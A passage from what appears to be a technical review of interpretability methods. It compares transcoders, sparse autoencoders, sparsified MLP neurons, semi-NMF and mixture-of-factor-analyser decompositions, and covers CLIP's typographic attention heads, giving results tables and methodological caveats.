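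For age, the method selected three heads, but removing them reduced $V$ only from 0.224 to 0.222. For guards, the occupation with the strongest age bias, $V$ rose from 0.238 to 0.247. Apart from their scores and labels, little evidence links these heads to age bias. Age bias may be spread over more heads, or the text vectors may be a poor way to find it. The dataset had only 55 images of non-binary people, too few to test each occupation for that group.

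### Written words that mislead CLIP

CLIP can read words in images, so it may classify a photograph of a cat with "Goose" written on it as a goose. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for this error and tried to switch them off.

They trained a transcoder with a separate encoder for each head. If $z_h$ is head $h$'s weighted average of value vectors, the transcoder computes

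$$f=\text{TopK}\big([z_1E_1;\dots;z_HE_H]+b\big),\qquad \hat y=fD+c .$$

Each encoder $E_h$ reads only its own head, so every feature belongs to one head, unlike in Kissane and colleagues' SAEs. A head can then be judged by its own features. The shared decoder $D$ combines the features of all heads to predict the attention layer's output after the output matrix. Liu and colleagues trained these transcoders on the last 20% of layers, with 128 active features per token.

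They then scored the features in two ways:

- **Clarity score:** the average similarity, in CLIP's own space, of the images that most strongly activate a feature. Pictures of Siamese cats resemble each other, but pictures that share only some lettering may have little else in common. A low score therefore suggests a text feature.
- **Text attribution score:** a measure of how much a feature depends on patches that contain text. Liu and colleagues add a word to the edge of an image, so they know where the text is.

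For the second score, let $a_j$ be the class token's attention to token $j$, and let $g_j$ be the dot product of that token's value vector with the feature's encoder vector. The derivative of the feature's input with respect to the attention score of token $j$ is

$$a_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k a_kg_k\Big).$$

If a text patch has $a_j=0.5$ and $g_j=4$, and all other tokens have $g_k=1$, the weighted average is 2.5. The derivative is then 0.5 · (4 − 2.5) = 0.75 for the text patch and negative for the other tokens, so more attention to the text would strengthen this feature. The final score compares the average positive derivative on text patches with that on other patches.

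Liu and colleagues averaged each score over a head's features and selected the most extreme heads in each layer. In those heads, they made the class token attend only to itself, so it received no information from the image patches there. The table gives object classification accuracy in per cent, averaged over five CLIP models. The last two rows come from a version that switches off a head only when its output is unusually large for an image without text.

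| Heads switched off | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100 with added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Chosen by clarity | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |
| Clarity, only when unusually active | 81.4 | 67.7 | 76.8 | 68.4 | 74.8 |
| Text attribution, only when unusually active | 81.2 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 70.5 | 76.2 |

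The largest gain for a single model was 46.9 points, on the Disentangling dataset, which has only 171 images. The average also does not show that the largest model, ViT-bigG/14, lost 3.3 points on clean images when heads were chosen by clarity. Switching heads off only when they were unusually active reduced this loss to 0.4 points.

Liu and colleagues ran the best-controlled intervention among these cases. For each model, they also switched off 20 random sets of heads from the same layers. On ImageNet-100 with added text, the average change from these random sets ranged from a loss of 5.1 points to a gain of 7.9. Switching off the heads chosen by clarity gained 12.8 to 23.3 points and beat the best random set for every model, though only by 0.2 points for ViT-bigG/14. On average, the random sets also reduced performance on clean images more.

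The label "reads text" may be too strong for these heads. In ViT-B/16, scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words, so the heads seem to detect the appearance of writing, whether or not it can be read. Even a blank border produced a fairly useful ranking in that model, which suggests that some of the heads also respond to borders. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much worse the edited models became at reading signs or labels when the text matters.

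Separate encoders improved one method of ranking heads but not another. Liu and colleagues compared them with an ordinary transcoder of the same size, trained on the joined head outputs, by checking how well each ranking matched the measured effect of switching heads off. In ViT-B/16, ranking by clarity scores gave a rank correlation of 0.71 with separate encoders and 0.49 with the ordinary transcoder. Ranking by text attribution gave about the same correlation with both (0.57 and 0.58), and a direct gradient measure that needed no dictionary did better, at 0.65. The ordinary transcoder also reconstructed the attention output more accurately than the separate encoders did.

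The ranking of heads by clarity barely changed when Liu and colleagues retrained the ViT-B/16 transcoders with two other random seeds, with correlations of at least 0.989. Each head's rank is based on an average over many features, so the ranking can be reproducible even if individual features are not.

The method was less successful in models that combine an image encoder with a language model. Switching off the selected heads slightly improved Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL on questions about images with misleading text. In Gemma 3, switching off random heads worked about as well on the easy and medium questions, and switching off the selected heads was better only on the hard ones. InternVL3.5 didn't improve significantly, and in its deeper layers two training runs selected mostly different heads.

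## Do these methods beat decomposition that ignores the architecture?

Comparisons of structure-aware and post hoc methods have given mixed results. Liu and colleagues found that using a separate encoder for each head helped them rank CLIP's heads by one measure but not by another. In the most closely matched comparison, transcoder features were easier to explain than SAE features. But a later study found that single MLP neurons, which need no learned dictionary, do as well as transcoders on several tests. Two methods that learn only from activations at a single location have also beaten SAEs at steering.

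### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test applies both methods to the same place in the same model, with the same training data, dictionary size and number of active features. A difference in any of these could explain a difference in the results.

Reconstruction error alone is not enough to compare SAEs with transcoders fairly, because the two methods have different tasks. Suppose an MLP multiplies its inputs, 2 and 3, and outputs 6. An SAE on the output receives the 6 and only has to rebuild it from features, while a transcoder receives the 2 and 3 and has to compute the 6. If both had the same reconstruction error, the transcoder would have solved the harder problem.

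Researchers can also put each reconstruction back into the model and measure how much the next-token loss rises, which gives more weight to errors that affect predictions. This test still favours the SAE somewhat, because the SAE needs the original MLP to compute its input, whereas a transcoder replaces the MLP. Readability scores work for both methods, but the model does not necessarily use a readable feature.

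### Transcoders against SAEs on the same MLPs

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, met most of these conditions. They trained TopK SAEs and transcoders to reproduce the same MLP outputs, with equal dictionary sizes, equal numbers of active features and the same 8 billion tokens of text. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear path from input to output:

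$$f(x)=\text{TopK}(xW_{\text{enc}}+b)\,W_{\text{dec}}+xW_{\text{skip}}+c .$$

To test how readable each feature was, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of it from 40 examples, then used the explanation to pick out the texts on which the feature was active from 50 active and 50 inactive examples. The table gives the model's accuracy over about 500 features, along with the rise in next-token loss, both in per cent. A dash means that there was no plain transcoder to test.

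| Model | Active features | Accuracy: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder | Loss increase: SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 70.2 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 67.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 72.7 | – | 83.8 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 71.7 | – | 79.4 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
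| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 75.8 | – | 79.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Most of the readability advantage doesn't depend on the skip connection, because plain transcoders had it too. Explanations of transcoder features also held up better for weak activations than explanations of SAE features did. This is good evidence that learning a layer's computation gives more readable features than compressing its output, at least for MLPs in small models.

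The advantage in loss depends on the skip connection. Without it, transcoders raised the loss more than SAEs did. The loss with these transcoders also increased when the number of active features doubled, which suggests that training was noisy or incomplete. A linear path can reproduce much of an MLP's computation, as Mickus and colleagues found for BERT. Part of the skip transcoder's accuracy comes from $W_{\text{skip}}$, whose interpretation Paulo and colleagues leave to future work.

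They also ran tests from SAEBench, a standard set of SAE evaluations. Classifiers recognised concepts, such as a text's language or sentiment, about as well from a few skip transcoder features as from a few SAE features. Both methods also showed feature absorption, though these results were noisy. In absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one, so a "starts with L" feature may stay off at "lion" because a separate "lion" feature is active.

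SAEBench's tests of unlearning and concept erasure measure causal control, but Paulo and colleagues could not adapt them to transcoders. These tests are designed for features that contain all the information in the residual stream at a token, whereas a transcoder's features describe only what one MLP adds. For the same reason, the results don't show that transcoders are better than SAEs trained on the residual stream. Paulo and colleagues suggest adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$, so that a skip transcoder also carries its input forward. But this would pass the rest of the residual stream through the linear path without splitting it into features.

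### Single neurons as a baseline

A transcoder learns a new dictionary for an MLP, although the MLP already has its own units, the neurons. Researchers moved away from neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked how much transcoders add.

Most recent language models use gated MLPs, in which neuron $i$ takes two linear readings of its input, $g_i$ and $u_i$, and has the activation

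$$a_i=\sigma(g_i)\,u_i ,$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of the ReLU. This activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two cases respond to different input directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. They keep the $k$ largest activations, usually 32 to 128, and set the others to zero. They compared these sparsified MLPs with open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

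| Test | Sparsified neurons | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the original model's predictions | better after a trained correction | worse |
| Reconstructing MLP outputs | worse with the same correction | better |
| 113 classification tasks using one feature, mean AUC | 0.811 to 0.856 | 0.762 to 0.845 |
| Feature chosen for a two-word phrase has that phrase in its top example | close to 0% | 75.6% |
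| Readability of the strongest activations | similar | similar |
| Readability over the full range of activations | worse | better |
| Replacement score with 10 to 100 active features | in between | Gemma Scope higher, TopK not |

Neurons had a higher average AUC than the transcoder on all eight models tested, by 0.011 to 0.071. The AUC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. In the readability test, Claude Haiku 4.5 saw ten excerpts for each of two features and had to decide which feature a new excerpt belonged to.

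The first result favours neurons partly because of how Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction, a linear map applied to each MLP's output. They trained it for both accurate reconstruction and agreement with the original model's predictions, and they describe this training only for the neurons. Without the correction, the sparsified MLPs of Gemma 3 4B did very badly. A transcoder with the same correction might also match the predictions better, so the comparison doesn't show that neurons alone contain the information needed for those predictions.

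A neuron can score well on a classification test for a phrase without representing the phrase itself. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test of 1,500 common phrases, such as "social security", the chosen neurons reached a mean AUC of 0.988, but the texts that activated them most strongly almost never contained the phrase. For transcoders on Qwen 3 4B, the text that activated a chosen feature most strongly contained the phrase for only 2.6% of features from a plain TopK transcoder, compared with 21.7% from a Matryoshka version.

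Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. These features are rare in early layers, but two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models they make up 5.9% of the dictionary in the 1-billion-parameter model and 37.1% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Because they fire often, they account for 57.9% and 82.8% of all feature activations there.

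Neuron features also seem to account for much of a transcoder's usefulness. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of neuron features linked to addition lowered accuracy on sums from 94.3% to 30.6%. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the derivatives of a transcoder and an MLP, which show how the output responds to small changes in the input. The transcoder's matrix of derivatives had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the MLP's. Neuron features alone also reached about 0.3, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. Part of the gap between the two groups follows from the definition of a neuron feature, since a feature with a neuron's weights will tend to have similar derivatives. But the transcoder's low overall similarity is a problem for anyone who uses it to explain how an MLP computes its output.

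Transcoders can still make neurons easier to understand. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings each were active in layer 22. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into cleaner features, including one specifically for red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model itself represents such features.

These results aren't evidence for ignoring the architecture, because neurons are part of it. A method that uses only the residual stream has no information about each neuron's input and output directions.

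### Do structure-aware features survive retraining?

SAEs and transcoders often learn different features when only the random seed changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

| Dictionary size | Shared features | Share of dictionary | Neuron features among the shared ones | Share of activations from shared features |
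|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 78% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 74% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 67% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 62% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 48% | 13.7% |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger only about doubled the number of shared features. The largest dictionary had about as many features as the layer had signed neurons (20,480), but fewer than half of those features were neuron features.

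It isn't clear whether transcoders are less stable than SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found 30% agreement for an SAE with 131,000 features, but on a different model. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), agreement between SAEs fell from 91.8% to 54.5% as the dictionary grew from 512 to 32,768 features, under a different matching rule. One-to-one matching may also miss some agreement, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the subspaces spanned by unstable SAE features recur even though the individual features rarely do.

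Short training could explain part of the instability. The TopK transcoders saw about 500 million tokens, while Paulo and colleagues used 8 billion. Features that did not match neurons stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine similarity of 0.48. Most active features moved much further in a transcoder that used the JumpReLU activation function instead.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried starting each encoder vector near a neuron's input direction. After training, 92% of the features still had an encoder vector close to a neuron's input direction (cosine similarity above 0.5), compared with 11% after a random start. Starting near neurons also sped up training and left fewer dead features. It would probably make repeat runs agree more, but that alone wouldn't show that the features were better. Archetypal SAEs, for example, had appeared stable because every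 run began from the same dictionary.

Their preliminary results for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are consistent with the concern about false shortcuts. In two CLTs, features that wrote more to later layers resembled individual neurons less, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. However, a feature that correctly combined the work of several MLPs would not match any single neuron either.

### Factoring neuron activations

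Semi-NMF, which has non-negative codes and unrestricted atoms, can also find combinations of neurons. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applies it to the neuron activations inside an MLP. Each row of $X$ contains one token's neuron activations, so each atom has one weight per neuron, and the method keeps only the largest of these weights. Multiplying an atom by the MLP's output matrix then gives the direction the atom writes to the residual stream.

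The researchers tested steering on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B by having each model continue the words "I think that" while they strengthened one feature. GPT-4o-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the feature's concept and on how fluent it was. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either score is low. The researchers tried seven strengths in both directions and kept the best result for each feature.

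Semi-NMF beat SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. It recognised new sentences about a concept roughly as well as public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. It beat SAEs of its own size trained on the same activations, but Shafran and colleagues had trouble training these small SAEs and think more tuning would help.

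The steering result is less conclusive than it looks because the dictionaries had very different sizes. The semi-NMF dictionary had 100 features, while the public SAEs had thousands, from which Shafran and colleagues drew 100 at random. A small dictionary may learn broader concepts that are easier to express in a short continuation.

In GPT-2 Large, strengthening the neurons shared by all the weekday features raised the scores of all seven day names. Strengthening the neurons found only in one day's feature raised that day's score and lowered most of the others.

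Semi-NMF uses activations from only one place in the model, so it is a post hoc method. But its success depends on structural choices the researchers made beforehand. They applied it to the layer of neurons inside the MLP, required each atom to use few neurons, and used the output matrix to turn atoms into steering directions. It isn't known whether the method would work as well on the residual stream. The researchers tested fewer than 500 features and did not compare different random starting points, which could lead to different solutions.

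### Regions instead of directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, use much less of the architecture. Their method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), divides the activations at one layer into regions. Each region has a centre $\mu_k$ and a small set of directions $W_k$ along which its activations vary. An activation is then approximately

$$x\approx\sum_k r_k(x)\,\big(\mu_k+z_k(x)W_k\big),$$

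where $r_k(x)$ is the probability that $x$ belongs to region $k$, and $z_k(x)$ gives its position within that region. The probabilities are non-negative and sum to one, like the codes in archetypal analysis. Unlike the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, however, MFA uses one mixture of centres instead of a sum of several mixtures.

They trained MFAs with 1,000 to 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on two residual-stream layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Llama 3.1 8B. Some regions covered a single word in different contexts, and others covered broad subjects such as films. To steer a model, they moved its activation towards a region's centre:

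$$x\to(1-\alpha)x+\alpha\mu_k .$$

At $\alpha=1$, the activation reaches the centre and stops there, which fits Fel and colleagues' proposal that a concept is a landmark rather than an unbounded direction. MFA's median steering score was roughly double that of SAEs on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, though MFA did less well in Llama's layer 8. The SAE edits added a multiple of a feature's direction, so the two methods differed both in how they changed the activation and in what they had learned.

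A second test used MIB, a benchmark that measures whether editing selected parts of an activation changes one variable, such as a place's continent or the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. MFA scored about 4 to 15 points higher than SAEs on all eight combinations of model and task, and lower than PCA on one. DAS, the best supervised method, scored higher than MFA on six of the eight, by up to 21 points on multiple-choice questions. MFA was trained on the benchmark's training data, but the SAE scores came from an earlier study, so the training data may not have been comparable.

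Shafran and colleagues also report that interpretable parts made up 96% of an MFA decomposition by length, compared with 29% for SAEs. These percentages don't measure quite the same thing, because people judged whether position within an MFA region was meaningful by comparing nearby and distant examples, whereas a language model judged whether SAE descriptions fitted the context.

MFA needs no weights, attention patterns or head outputs. Its results still depend on which layer the researchers choose, and it can't show how the model moved an activation into a region.

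### What SAE scores miss

Producing more readable features than an SAE may matter little if readable features don't behave as their labels suggest. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, using artificial sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain.

Most SAE features responded to only one of the concepts, although it generally took about ten features to capture a concept fully. This suggests that steering one feature should leave the other concepts alone. To test this, the researchers set the best feature for each concept value, such as "past tense", to five times its maximum activation. They then measured how much the evidence for each value changed in the model's last layer. Selectivity is

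$$\frac{|\text{change in the intended value}|}{\sum|\text{changes in values of the other concepts}|}.$$

When concepts were nearly uncorrelated in the SAE's training data, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 for ReLU SAEs on Gemma to 0.84 for TopK SAEs on Pythia, so the combined side effects were larger than the intended effect. However, selectivity divides the intended effect by the sum of seven to nine side effects, so a feature could score about 0.25 even if its intended effect were twice as large as each side effect.

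When Mueller and colleagues steered two features together, the result almost exactly equalled the sum of their separate effects, so the side effects did not come from interactions between features. Features can therefore act independently of each other and still each change several concepts. The experiments covered only SAEs and simple classifiers, so transcoder features might be more or less selective.

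Average scores can also hide differences between common and rare features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated more than 600 SAEs and sampled over 28,000 features. It grouped features by dominance, the average share of a token's total feature activation that comes from one feature. A language model read each feature's explanation and tried to rank three texts by how strongly they activated the feature. The model got the full order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% by chance.

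This difference is small, and two of the seven SAE designs did not show it clearly. The evidence for redundancy is stronger. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many near-duplicate connections per feature as the average active feature. One pair of features in an SAE for Pythia-160M fired in mostly different contexts, one on "the" and the other on possessives such as "my". But adding either feature's direction made the model more likely to predict "aim" and had similar effects on its other predictions. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding, which can keep the number of active features low while splitting one function among several labels.

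The same sampling problem affects comparisons with transcoders. Paulo and colleagues averaged readability over a sample of features without giving more weight to the most active ones. In a Gemma 3 1B transcoder, a random sample of 500 would contain only about 30 neuron features, although neuron features produce more than half of the activations. A method could therefore score higher on average but still give worse explanations of typical predictions.

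### The comparisons by criterion

There are also some direct comparisons of Lorsa and crosscoders with SAEs. The gains from temporal methods aren't evidence that using the architecture helps, because those methods don't use the model's own attention. Replacement scores for CLTs don't settle whether CLTs beat methods that ignore the architecture either, because the published comparisons were mainly between different CLTs.

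In the table, "direct" means a study compared both methods on the same measure. "Indirect" means the evidence comes from separate studies, related measures or the methods' design. "Untested" means none of the studies discussed so far made the comparison.

| Criterion | Transcoders against SAEs | Lorsa against SAEs | Crosscoders against SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Direct: better with a skip connection, worse without | Direct: SAEs better, but with an easier task | Untested |
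| Readability | Direct: transcoders better | Direct: about equal | Indirect: classification results depend on the design |
| Stability | Indirect: both vary between seeds | Untested | Untested |
| Causal control | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Explanation of computation | Indirect: transcoders link inputs to outputs, but match the MLP's derivatives poorly | Indirect: Lorsa links source tokens to outputs, with example circuits | Untested |
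| Cost | Indirect: similar number of weights, plus any skip matrix | Indirect: about twice as many weights per feature | Indirect: about as many weights as one SAE per layer |
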